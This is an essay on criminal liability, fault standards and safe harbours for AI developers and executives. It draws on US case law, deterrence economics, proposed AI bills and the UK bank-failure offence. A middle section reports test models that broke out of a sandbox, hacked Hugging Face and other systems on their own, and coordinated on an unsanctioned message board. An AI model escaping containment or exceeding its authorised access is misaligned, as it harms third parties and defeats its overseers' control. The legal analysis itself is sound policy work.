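# Safe harbours in criminal laws on AI: punishing reckless leaders without deterring careful ones

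## How criminal liability can deter careful developers, and what a safe harbour changes

A safe harbour shields a person from legal liability if they meet stated conditions. Safe harbours are common in tax, finance and medicine, where a legislature or regulator pairs a broad prohibition with a list of conditions that a cautious person can satisfy in advance. They now matter for artificial intelligence because lawmakers, including some in the United States, have begun to propose criminal penalties for companies and executives whose AI systems cause serious harm. Those penalties would fall mainly on frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) and the people who run them.

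Supporters of criminal penalties for AI leaders want to stop a leader who knows that a model is dangerous from releasing it anyway. The same penalties can also deter a leader who has tested a model properly, found a small remaining risk and correctly concluded that the benefits are larger. Economists call this overdeterrence, which happens when fear of punishment stops conduct whose benefits exceed its harms, or leads to precautions whose burdens exceed the harm they prevent. Judging whether a safe harbour can reduce overdeterrence without also protecting reckless people requires some details of criminal law and some simple arithmetic.

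### How an offence is built

A hypothetical statute might make it a crime to cause a death by recklessly releasing an AI model. Releasing the model is the conduct and the death is the result. Recklessness is the fault requirement, or required state of mind, also called *mens rea* or scienter. Some offences add a circumstance, such as the developer having no licence. These are all elements of the offence, and in common-law countries the prosecution must ordinarily prove every element beyond reasonable doubt.

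Suppose the statute also excuses a developer who took all reasonable precautions. This is a due diligence defence, a kind of affirmative defence that the accused must raise, and often prove, once the prosecution has proved the elements of the offence. The accused usually has to prove it only by a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. But if the jury thinks the precautions were as likely to be reasonable as unreasonable, a developer who has to prove they were reasonable loses, even though the evidence would fall far short of proving beyond reasonable doubt that they were unreasonable.

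Drafters choose whether to make a fact an element of an offence or a defence to it. The *Model Penal Code* is a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and that many US states have borrowed from. It counts among the elements anything that "negatives an excuse or justification" for the conduct, so the prosecution must disprove many excuses. But a defendant who reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that later turned out to be wrong, such as an administrative grant of permission, must prove that defence by a preponderance of the evidence.

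The burden of proof can also be split, so that the accused must produce some evidence and the prosecution must then persuade the jury. The U.S. Supreme Court split it this way in *Ruan v. United States* (2022), a case about doctors who prescribed controlled drugs. Once there is evidence that a prescription was authorised, the government must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the doctor knowingly or intentionally acted without authority, according to Mondaq's *Ruan v. United States Reinforces Importance of Mens Rea*. A concurring justice complained that the majority had made this up "out of thin air", according to the legal news site JD Supra, since the usual standard for an affirmative defence is a preponderance of the evidence. For some British offences, Parliament has instead made the company prove its own diligence.

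### The levels of fault

The *Model Penal Code* has four levels of fault, while strict liability requires no fault. The table compares them using an invented case in which a company releases a model, a criminal group uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, and patients die. Only the chief executive's state of mind changes from row to row.

| Level | What the prosecution must show | The same release |
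|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A conscious object of causing the result | She releases the model so that the group can attack the hospital |
| Knowledge | Awareness that the result is practically certain | She has no wish to hurt anyone, but she knows the group's plan and is sure it will work |
| Recklessness | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would do | She has read a test report warning of such attacks and releases the model unrepaired to beat a rival's launch |
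| Negligence | Failure to notice such a risk, in gross deviation from a reasonable person's care | She never ordered the tests that any reasonable developer would have run, and has no idea of the danger |
| Strict liability | No state of mind at all | She ordered the tests, repaired what they revealed and took outside advice; the group used a technique that nobody foresaw |

Proof of a higher level of fault satisfies a requirement for a lower one, so a prosecutor who must prove recklessness can do so by proving knowledge. If a statute doesn't specify a level of fault, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness. The drafters allowed strict liability only for minor violations and for offences in other statutes where the legislature's purpose to impose it "plainly appears".

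Recklessness is awkward to apply to AI. A chief executive who orders thorough tests will learn about risks and consciously run some of them when she releases the model, so awareness alone doesn't distinguish her from the reckless executive in the table. A jury would have to distinguish them by deciding whether the risk was "unjustifiable" and the conduct a "gross deviation", and it will make that judgment after people have died. An executive who orders no tests may escape liability under a rule that requires recklessness, because she never learns about the risks. The Code partly addresses this problem for crimes that require knowledge. It treats a person as knowing a fact if she is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless she actually believes that it does not. For crimes that require recklessness, a prosecutor would have to argue that refusing to look was itself the conscious disregard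 of a risk.

### How an executive answers for a company's offence

The head of a large company seldom commits the prohibited act personally, but American courts can still hold that person criminally liable under food and drug law.

Buffalo Pharmacal Company bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them across state lines. Prosecutors charged the company and its president, Dotterweich, with shipping adulterated and misbranded drugs. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich on all three counts. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Justice Frankfurter, writing for the majority, held that Congress had dispensed with "awareness of some wrongdoing" and that everyone with a "responsible share" in the shipment commits the offence. He admitted that this could cause hardship, but thought Congress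 had preferred to place it on people who at least had the opportunity to inform themselves rather than on a public that was "wholly helpless". He declined to define which employees have a responsible share and left that to "the good sense of prosecutors", trial judges and juries. Justice Murphy objected in dissent that guilt is personal. Nobody had proved, or even claimed, that Dotterweich knew of the shipments.

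The statute already contained a safe harbour for dealers who had received the goods in good faith. They escaped the criminal penalties if they produced a signed guaranty from the supplier that the goods were not adulterated or misbranded. Frankfurter read this as protecting everyone involved in the shipment, including officers, but Dotterweich had no guaranty to produce.

Park, the defendant in the other leading case, ran Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about insanitary conditions in a Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse, and when they returned in March 1972 they found improvement but also some contaminated food. Acme pleaded guilty, but Park did not. He testified that his vice president for legal affairs had told him the Baltimore manager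 was taking corrective action. He also said he did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. Under cross-examination he conceded that the system for handling sanitation "wasn't working perfectly". The jury convicted him on all five counts.

In *United States v. Park* (1975), Chief Justice Burger upheld that conviction too. He wrote that responsible officers have a duty to seek out and remedy violations and, above all, to put measures in place so that violations do not occur. The government makes its basic case by showing that the defendant's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. But Congress had not demanded what is "objectively impossible", so an officer may claim that he was "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation if he produces evidence of this. The government must still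 prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had that power.

The claim of powerlessness gives a careful executive little protection. Burger maintained that a "responsible share" implies some blameworthiness, but he measured it against "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance". A chief executive can nearly always do more, such as closing a warehouse or, at an AI company, cancelling a release. The claim leaves no room to argue that doing so would have been a bad idea. The doctrine is still good law. Subject to Inquiry's *Executive Order on Overcriminalization* (2025) notes that a misdemeanour conviction under the food and drug statute requires no showing of intent.

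### Why uncertain liability overdeters

A developer also has to act before knowing how a court will read words such as "reasonable" and "unjustifiable". *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) is the standard economic analysis of this problem. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper, sets out the derivation.

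One of their illustrations is a railway whose sparks can set fire to neighbouring fields. Let x be the amount of risk the railway creates. More trains, or less spending on spark arresters, raise x and bring the railway a benefit B(x), while the neighbours bear an expected loss L(x). The best level for society, x\*, is the point at which a little more risk would bring the railway exactly as much as it costs the neighbours, so that B′(x\*) = L′(x\*). A court will make the railway pay the whole loss if x turns out to be above the legal limit. The railway doesn't know where the court will put that limit. It knows only the probability F(x) that a given level of risk will prove to be too high, and so it expects to keep B(x) − F(x)L(x). Differentiate that expression, put in x\*, and the railway's gain from taking slightly more risk than is best comes out as

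[1 − F(x\*)] × L′(x\*) − F′(x\*) × L(x\*)

The railway takes too little care if the total is positive and too much if it is negative. The term before the minus sign reflects the chance that the railway never pays for the extra damage, which encourages too little care. The term after it encourages too much, because taking more care lowers the chance that the railway has to pay at all. If it doesn't have to pay, it avoids the entire bill, including losses that would have occurred even if it had obeyed the law.

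The sudden jump in the penalty at the legal limit therefore causes the excessive care. When Calfee and Craswell modelled a penalty that covered only the harm above the limit, so that a slight violation brought almost no punishment, the incentive to take too much care disappeared. The jump is extreme in criminal law, because an executive who barely crosses the line is still a convicted criminal. Calfee and Craswell also showed that people may take too much care even when courts are unbiased and the possible limits are scattered evenly on both sides of the best level. Aversion to risk strengthens the effect, and people facing prison can't spread that risk as shareholders can spread the risk of a corporate fine over many investments.

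Uncertainty can also produce too little care. *Probabilistic Compliance* (Raskolnikov, 2017) reproduces one of the 1986 simulations, in which the best level of risky activity is 500 and the possible legal limits are centred on that level.

| Spread of possible limits (standard deviation) | Level the actor chooses | Against the best level of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 497 | Almost exactly right |
| 50 | 425 | Too much care |
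| 100 | 407 | Too much care, the worst case |
| 200 | 429 | Too much care |
| 400 | 500 | Right, by coincidence |
| 500 | 529 | Too little care |
| 1,000 | 626 | Far too little care |

When the law is extremely vague, a little extra care hardly changes the odds of liability, so it isn't worth taking. Overdeterrence is worst at moderate uncertainty, so a safe harbour that only partly clarifies the law could overdeter more than having none. A provision that reduces the spread from 1,000 to 100 makes this actor too cautious instead of too reckless, and only a very clear line brings the choice back to about 500.

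Raskolnikov doubts the model's practical use because it measures behaviour against a social optimum that, for many laws, nobody can locate. Nobody has a firm estimate of the optimum for AI releases either. His own simulations produced a more modest result that seems more robust. As the law becomes clearer, people generally choose positions that are more likely to be lawful, and they also make larger private gains. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, observe that big, well-advised corporations will even accept less advantageous rules as long as the rules are clear. So a company's wish for a safe harbour is poor evidence that the harbour would benefit anyone else.

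There is also a case for leaving the law vague. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, point out that under a clear standard, people who differ greatly in how easily they can take care bunch at exactly the required level, because doing more earns them nothing. A vague standard gives those who can easily do more a reason to do it. Safe harbours seem to share the drawback of clear standards, because a developer that has met the listed conditions has no legal reason to go further, even if it could easily go far beyond them.

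### A worked example

In a simplified example with invented figures, a leader releases a model if the private benefit b exceeds p × S, where p is the leader's estimate of the chance of conviction and S is the personal harm from a conviction. Here, S is 100.

A careful leader expects a benefit of 2 from releasing a model and a loss of 100 if she is convicted. She has done the safety work, but the standard is vague and juries make mistakes, so she puts her probability of conviction, p, at 3%. Her expected loss is 3, so she doesn't release the model. This is overdeterrence if the release would have done more good than harm. It can happen easily because most of the good goes to other people, while she alone would be convicted. If the legislature adds a safe harbour and meeting its conditions cuts her p to 0.5%, her expected loss falls to 0.5 and she releases the model.

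A reckless leader expects a benefit of 6 from skipping the safety work, because the product gets out sooner. With a 30% chance of conviction, his expected loss is 30, so he is deterred. Suppose his lawyers then meet the terms of the safe harbour by producing the documents and appointing the committee, but the model stays the same. This is box-ticking compliance, which means meeting the formal conditions of a rule without reducing the risk it is aimed at, and there is plenty of evidence of it in other fields. If it cuts his chance of conviction to 5%, his expected loss falls to 5, which is less than the benefit, and he releases too.

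With these numbers, a harbour has to bring the careful leader below 2% and keep the reckless one above 6%. Bringing her only to 2.5% achieves nothing, and leaving him at 7% does no damage, even though he gains something from it. A harbour therefore has to be judged on two error rates: how often it leaves careful people exposed and how often it protects reckless ones. These errors may not matter equally. If one reckless release does as much harm as fifty careful releases do good, a harbour that frees forty careful leaders for every reckless one causes net harm.

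### Four ways to lower the risk for careful people

A scienter floor bars conviction below a stated level of fault, such as recklessness. A defence of good-faith compliance, usually in the form of due diligence, acquits an accused who took all reasonable precautions to avoid the offence. Reliance on a recognised standard protects a developer who followed a published safety framework or technical standard that has legal effect. Advance approval is a licence, certificate or written opinion that the developer obtains from a regulator before acting.

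American judges have often imposed a fault requirement themselves. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court, in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.*, refused to read the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, as creating strict liability crimes. In *Ruan* the justices gave overdeterrence as a reason for demanding strong proof of fault, because lawful and unlawful prescriptions are often hard to tell apart. Under a scienter floor, the prosecution carries the burden of proof and the careful person has no paperwork to file. But she may learn whether it protects her only at trial, when a jury decides what she knew. A recognised standard or an advance approval can settle much more beforehand, but it also gives the box-ticker a definite target. A due diligence defence lies somewhere in between, and much depends on who has to prove what.

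### Why not lower the penalty, or trust prosecutors?

A lower penalty would solve the worked example. If S falls from 100 to 60, the careful leader faces an expected cost of 1.8, so she releases, while the reckless leader faces 18 and still doesn't. That is a better result than the harbour his lawyers gamed, but it depends on his benefit being small. If his benefit were 20, the original penalty would deter him (30 against 20) but the reduced one would not (18 against 20). A lower penalty reduces everyone's expected cost in the same proportion, whereas a harbour, if it works, changes the odds mainly for careful people. A legislature can also reduce S only so far, because the conviction itself hurts. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, Dotterweich's penalty was a $500 fine and 60 days' probation, and Park's was $250. Park still appealed, presumably for reasons other than the money.

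Prosecutors can leave careful people alone, as Frankfurter expected. For a long time they mostly did, but their practice later shifted without any change in the law. FDLI's *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine* recounts that cases against responsible officers were rare for three decades after *Park*, until executives of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty to misdemeanours. Prosecutors had not alleged that the executives personally knew of the wrongdoing. Insurance Journal's *Healthcare Execs Facing ‘Responsible Corporate Officer’ Strict Liability* (2011) reported that three former executives of the device maker Synthes received prison sentences of five to nine months in 2011 over an illegal test of a bone cement.

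Prosecutors seem to be selective. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Recent Sentencing of Corporate Executives for FDCA Violations* says that an executive can face a misdemeanour charge without having participated in the violation, but that participation is a factor in deciding whether to recommend the charge. Venable (2017) told clients that a case against an executive who was neither involved nor aware would be surprising. Synthes is not a clear example of careful people being prosecuted either, since the government said that the company had tried to cover up its conduct after three patients died. But prosecutors still use the doctrine. Daoust and Johnson's *United States v. Winslow* describes its role in the prosecution of three top executives of Magellan Diagnostics, and Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026) reports several criminal cases against individuals over medical devices in 2025.

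A defendant can't rely in court on a prosecutor's habit of not charging careful developers, and a new administration can drop that habit. A safe harbour written into the statute binds judges as well as prosecutors, so a leader can plan around it. However, prosecutorial discretion allows charges against an executive whose compliance file looks like a sham. If the statute makes the file a sufficient defence, that executive escapes conviction.

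## US bills to prosecute AI companies and the state of mind they require

In early July 2026 OpenAI began testing how well several of its models could hack. It lowered their usual guardrails and confined them to a sandbox, a test environment that could reach the internet only through another company's software. On 9 July the models found a flaw in that software and got out. Two days later, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack anyone, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) puts the attack at roughly 17,000 actions in under two days. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 agents (copies of the models working on their own) took part, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

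Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. But no employee did what the reports describe, and Johnson (2026) found in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that experts disagreed about which law, if any, prosecutors could use.

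### The gap in the hacking statute

The obvious charge would be under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking statute, which punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. Johnson explains that Justice Department prosecutors must be ready to show that the accused knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. For the Hugging Face attack, they would need to show that a human being knew, at the time, that the agents were inside someone else's computers without permission.

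Leonard Bailey, who once headed a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not look to the current CFAA. He also doubted that an amendment would help, because such statutes are supposed to be technology-neutral. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, who said that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and that "no one could be liable under current law".

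Cohen and colleagues see a possible route to liability in a clause of the CFAA that covers a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and as a result "recklessly causes damage". They argue that running a strong hacking model with its safeguards off and some link to the outside could count as reckless disregard of a known risk. That may be right, but the recklessness in that clause concerns the damage. The access must still be intentional, and lowering a model's guardrails does not mean that a company intends the model to enter Hugging Face's systems.

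The precedents they cite don't close this gap. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a programmer whose self-replicating program spread across university, government and military computers, but Morris had written the program to get into other people's machines. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil case, the carmaker had deliberately sent out the software update that caused the damage.

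Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and AI lawyer, thinks companies can no longer plead ignorance. In his view, only the first company to have such an incident could say it hadn't known what its agents could do, and after several incidents another one is "at a minimum knowing". There have been several. Shortly after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations, and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) mentions further hacks of government websites and outside companies.

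Kajunju's argument seems right about awareness of a risk but doubtful about knowledge. Suppose, with invented figures, that each test has a 1% chance of ending in a break-out. A company that runs 500 such tests can be more than 99% sure that at least one will end in a break-out, yet before any single test it expects nothing to go wrong. A prosecutor has to charge a particular intrusion. The company's general experience would help to prove recklessness, the conscious disregard of a risk, but the CFAA requires intentional access. Congress would have to change that requirement to make use of Kajunju's argument.

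### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill to prosecute AI companies on 1 October 2026. News reports differ on whether it had been introduced. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, described it as introduced, but a day later LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reported plans to introduce it. The bill has not become law.

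The bill would amend the CFAA. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, lists three main provisions, on operators, developers and prosecutors.

**Operators.** The people or businesses that run an agent would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that it would "recklessly" cause hacking damage or loss. The wording is odd because recklessness is a human state of mind, and no court has a test for whether software disregards a risk. If "recklessly" describes the operator, the clause sets an ordinary recklessness standard. If the operator must know that damage will follow, the offence is much harder to prove, and an operator who thought damage was only likely would not be liable. Roll Call reports that Hawley described the offence as reckless deployment, so the sponsors probably intend the lower standard.

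A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, and the *Model Penal Code* defines negligence in almost the same words ("should be aware"). A developer could therefore be convicted without having noticed the danger. The reported clause may even require less fault than the Code's version of negligence, since the Code requires a gross deviation from reasonable care and the clause requires only a failure to put reasonable safeguards in place. Hawley, however, told the hearing that he had in mind a company that makes its product "in a reckless kind of way", which is a higher level of fault than negligence.

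The facts a developer must know are a bigger problem than the standard of knowledge. The developer must know, or have reason to know, that its agent *can* hack. Every frontier developer knows this about its best models because it measures their hacking skill before release, as OpenAI was doing in July. Raising the standard from "should have known" to "knew" would protect a small company that did not know what its agent could do, but it would do almost nothing to protect a frontier developer. To protect that developer, the law would have to make prosecutors prove that the company knew its safeguards might well fail.

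The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents show how much depends on this choice. OpenAI deliberately lowered its models' guardrails and relied on the sandbox. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that left some test environments connected to the internet, even though the models' instructions said they had no access. The table assumes that both companies described their conduct accurately.

| Rule | OpenAI's test | Anthropic's tests |
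|---|---|---|
| Intentional unauthorised access (the CFAA's main offence) | No liability, since nobody meant the agents to break in | No liability, for the same reason |
| Recklessness about an escape | Arguable: staff knew of the link and the lowered guardrails, and a jury would decide whether the risk was justified | Probably no liability, unless somebody knew of the connection |
| No reasonable safeguards, and knew or should have known the agent could hack | Depends entirely on whether the sandbox was reasonable | Serious exposure, because a jury may think that any reasonable company would have checked the connection |

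Oddly, the reported developer clause could be harder on Anthropic's mistake than on OpenAI's decision. OpenAI's sandbox with one controlled link is at least a deliberate safeguard, whereas Anthropic's unnoticed open connection looks careless. A recklessness rule would probably be harder on OpenAI's decision.

Making the absence of "reasonable safeguards" an element of the offence has one advantage over a due diligence defence. Prosecutors must ordinarily prove that element beyond reasonable doubt, so a developer whose precautions were borderline should be acquitted. But a safe harbour needs stated conditions, and the word "reasonable" doesn't provide them. The reported clauses don't specify whether a sandbox may have a link to the outside, or how many people must approve a test with lowered guardrails. A jury will decide these questions already knowing that the sandbox failed. Like the railway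 in Craswell and Calfee, a developer may overspend on precautions because she doesn't know how much is enough.

The bill would let the US Attorney General and state attorneys general prosecute operators and developers for CFAA hacking offences, including conspiracies and attempts. Attempt liability probably adds little to the developer clause, because a person cannot sensibly attempt to be negligent. The states' role could matter more, because fifty more offices would form their own views on which safeguards are reasonable, and a developer could rely even less on one prosecutor's restraint.

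Murphy has said that executives might go to jail if their products cause damage. The reported clauses include no rule for attributing a company's fault to its executives. Prosecutors would have to show that an executive was personally at fault or helped to commit the offence, unless they could persuade a court to extend the *Park* doctrine from food and drug law to AI.

### The GUARD Act

Hawley also sponsored the GUARD Act, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3062* (2025), a bill on chatbots and children. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April 2026. According to the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), the bill "imposes criminal penalties on companies" whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves or commit violence. The summary makes the bill sound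 like it imposes strict liability for anything a chatbot outputs.

Hawley's October 2025 bill was more demanding. It covered anyone who designs, develops or offers a chatbot while knowing or recklessly disregarding the fact that it poses a risk of soliciting minors into sexually explicit conduct, or that it encourages suicide, self-injury or imminent violence. The penalty was a fine of up to $100,000 per offence, with no prison term. The bill's definition of a chatbot excluded narrow tools that can't respond outside a limited purpose, so it probably wouldn't cover a shop's automated returns desk.

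Recklessness, the minimum state of mind required, is a higher standard than "should have known". But the sexual-content offence applies it to whether the chatbot "poses a risk", and no developer of a general-purpose chatbot can reduce that risk to zero. A developer that tests thoroughly might find that its chatbot produces a forbidden reply once in ten million conversations, and it would then know that the chatbot poses a risk. The usual definition of recklessness would protect this developer, because it requires a substantial and unjustifiable risk. But if a court read the bill literally, the developer's own test results could be enough to prove that it knew of the risk. The clause on suicide and violence is safer for a careful company because it covers what the chatbot does rather than what it might do.

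### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed much heavier penalties. Their bill, announced in September 2026 but not enacted, would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has written safety rules. A person who "attempts to violate or circumvent" these provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company that did so would face the "corporate death penalty" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

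The ban covers systems that surpass human intelligence, could overthrow governments, or have dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. The sponsors' announcement contains no defence for a developer who trains a model in the honest but mistaken belief that it has none of these abilities. It also specifies no state of mind apart from whatever "attempts" and "circumvent" imply, so the developer's protection would depend largely on how courts read the offence.

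Those two words would give her some protection. Attempt ordinarily requires a purpose to commit the crime, and a developer who thinks her model is well below the threshold has no such purpose. Her protection is less certain for completed violations, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Staples v. United States* (1994) suggests she would have some there too. Staples owned an unregistered rifle that could fire automatically. The law treated it as a machine gun, and he faced up to ten years in prison. He said he hadn't known it could fire automatically. The statute didn't specify whether a defendant had to know this, and the Court required the government to prove that he knew of the features that brought the rifle within the law. By the same reasoning, prosecutors under a 20-year statute would have to prove that the developer knew what her model could do, unless Congress clearly provided otherwise.

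*Staples* protects defendants who are mistaken about the facts, but it doesn't help a developer who has read every test result and wrongly concludes that the model does not "surpass human intelligence" in the legal sense. Her mistake is about the law, and such mistakes are seldom an excuse. It is an easy mistake to make, since current models beat experts at some tasks and fail at others most people find simple. She could argue that the definition is too vague to enforce, or rely on an official interpretation if the new regulator had issued one.

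Sanders' office compares the 20-year maximum to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Unlike someone building a nuclear weapon, an AI developer may discover what her system can do only after training has finished, when she has already "developed" the banned system. The bill would have the new agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of superintelligent systems, which depends on somebody reporting them. The announcement offers no immunity for reporting, so a developer who fears that a jury won't believe her mistake was honest has a strong reason to keep quiet. Expressly protecting prompt disclosure would remove much of that reason.

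### The case for a scienter floor

Requiring prosecutors to prove at least recklessness directly protects people who make honest mistakes. If Anthropic's account of its misconfiguration is right, nobody chose to run the risk, so a prison sentence could do little to prevent such a mistake, and its staff would have a good defence under this rule. Justice Murphy's objection in *Dotterweich*, that guilt is personal, has more force when the penalty is 20 years in prison than when it is a $500 fine.

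A floor also needs no regulator. The United States could adopt one now without deciding which sandbox designs are adequate or who should certify them, and the floor would not go out of date when the models change. This should suit an administration that prefers liability to new rules. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate".

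The protection is weaker for a developer who looks for risks and finds some. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every guardrail decision before making it, including the risk assessment, the containment measures and the names of those who approved it. They think this record can be an effective defence to a charge of recklessness. But prosecutors can also use it to prove that the developer was aware of the risk, leaving her to argue that the risk was justified. Raising the minimum state of mind from recklessness to knowledge would solve this problem, but it would also let an executive escape conviction after releasing a model that he believed had a one-in-five chance of causing a disaster, because he was not practically certain of the result.

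### The case against, and some replies

Knowledge inside a company is spread among its employees. In a test like OpenAI's, one engineer might know that the outside software is poorly maintained, and another that the model is good at finding unknown flaws, while the manager who approves the test knows neither fact. Together, those facts would give the company good reason to expect an escape, but no individual would have consciously disregarded the risk.

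American courts have a partial remedy for cases in which no single employee knew enough to make the company guilty. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about unreported cash withdrawals, an appeal court let the jury add together what different employees knew and attribute the total to the bank. Other courts have been wary of using this method to establish criminal intent when no individual employee had it. The method also applies only to companies, so prosecutors cannot use it to imprison an executive for what several engineers knew between them.

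Agents make the problem worse because important information may never reach a person. The agents in the July attack exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and Sen. Bernie Sanders's office complains that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. What the agents wrote to one another doesn't show what any employee knew. But the messages survived, and METR could study them. Investigators may have a far better record of an AI incident than of a warehouse with rats, and if employees received alerts and ignored them, the logs may show that too.

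Outsiders also find fault hard to prove. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, calls proof of negligence an "impossible burden" when the safety choices are hidden inside a few laboratories. Proving recklessness beyond reasonable doubt is even harder. But the institute is arguing for strict civil liability on behalf of victims, who can't search a laboratory, whereas prosecutors can use warrants and grand juries. Requiring a minimum level of fault for crimes also leaves Congress free to make companies compensate victims without proof of fault. LaCasse reported that Ohm recommended strict liability for serious injuries and deaths, and Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill would likewise make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Combining strict civil liability with a minimum level of fault for crimes seems more sensible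 than lowering the criminal standard to serve both punishment and compensation, although large damages can overdeter a company too.

The most troubling objection is that a recklessness floor can reward a leader for not testing. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a test costs her 1 and has a one-in-five chance of revealing a fault that would cost 10 to repair. Testing and repairing then costs her 3 on average. Suppose also that she would count a conviction as a loss of 100, and that under a recklessness floor she has a 1% chance of being convicted if she releases without testing. Her expected loss from skipping the test is only 1, so she skips it. If a negligence standard raised the chance of conviction to 5%, her expected loss would be 5 and she would test.

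Courts can punish some of this ignorance. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge if the defendant believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. An executive who cancels a test because she fears the result meets that standard. An executive who never thought about the danger does not, though by Kajunju's argument, each publicised incident makes it harder to believe that she never did.

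Congress could deal with the rest by requiring specified tests and making it a separate offence to knowingly skip them. Prosecutors would then have to prove only that the leader knew the tests had not taken place, which is far easier than proving what she believed about an untested model. This duty would make the floor less simple, since someone would have to choose the tests and keep the list current.

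## The UK offence of causing a bank to fail

The United Kingdom already has an offence for leaders whose risky decisions harm people outside their own firms. In 2008 taxpayers rescued several large British banks, including Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), and nobody who had run one went to prison for bringing it down. Parliament responded by creating a new offence in section 36 of the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013*. The offence has applied since 7 March 2016, so prosecutors have had ten years to use it, and its text is settled, unlike that of the American AI bills.

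### What the prosecution must prove

Only a senior manager can commit the offence, meaning someone who performs a function that the regulators have designated as senior management. The definitions in the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013* cover banks, building societies and the investment firms whose soundness the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises. They leave out insurers and credit unions. The prosecution must then prove four things:

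1. The manager took or agreed to a decision about how the firm, or another in its group, would carry on its business, or failed to take steps she could have taken to prevent that decision.
2. At the time, she was aware of a risk that carrying out the decision might cause the firm to fail.
3. In all the circumstances, her conduct fell "far below what could reasonably be expected" of a person in her position.
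4. Carrying out the decision did cause the firm to fail.

The maximum sentence is seven years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both.

A bank can legally "fail" while still operating. The definition includes insolvency, a rescue under the Bank of England's statutory powers, and a finding that the firm probably can't meet claims covered by the deposit-protection scheme. The definition may still be too narrow. The government rescued RBS by buying its shares, and a bank rescued that way today might not meet the definition. In that case its managers, however badly they had behaved, would not have committed the offence.

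Section 36 doesn't contain the word "reckless", although politicians called the offence reckless misconduct. The awareness condition is easy to meet because it requires awareness only of "a risk", not of a substantial one. Banks run on borrowed money, so a competent director knows that almost any large decision could cause the bank to fail if conditions were bad enough. A careful director is therefore more likely to meet this condition than a complacent one. Her main protection is the third condition, because an ordinary mistake, even a negligent one, doesn't fall "far below" the standard. Sajid Javid, then a Treasury minister, compared this condition to the test for corporate manslaughter, according to Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Bill Debate* (2013).

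The table shows how the conditions combine for four invented directors who each approve the takeover of a rival bank.

| Director | Aware of the risk? | Far below the standard? | Takeover sinks the bank? | Guilty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examined the rival's loans, took advice, and met a crash that few people expected | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Read a warning that the deal could be fatal and skipped the checks to finish before a competitor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
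| Never asked for a risk report and sincerely thought the deal was safe | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ignored the same warning as the second director, but markets rose | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The first director took a defensible risk that went badly, and she doesn't have to prove a defence or show that she followed an approved procedure. The third escapes liability because any rule that requires awareness of a risk fails to cover people who don't look for one, and the fourth escapes only by luck.

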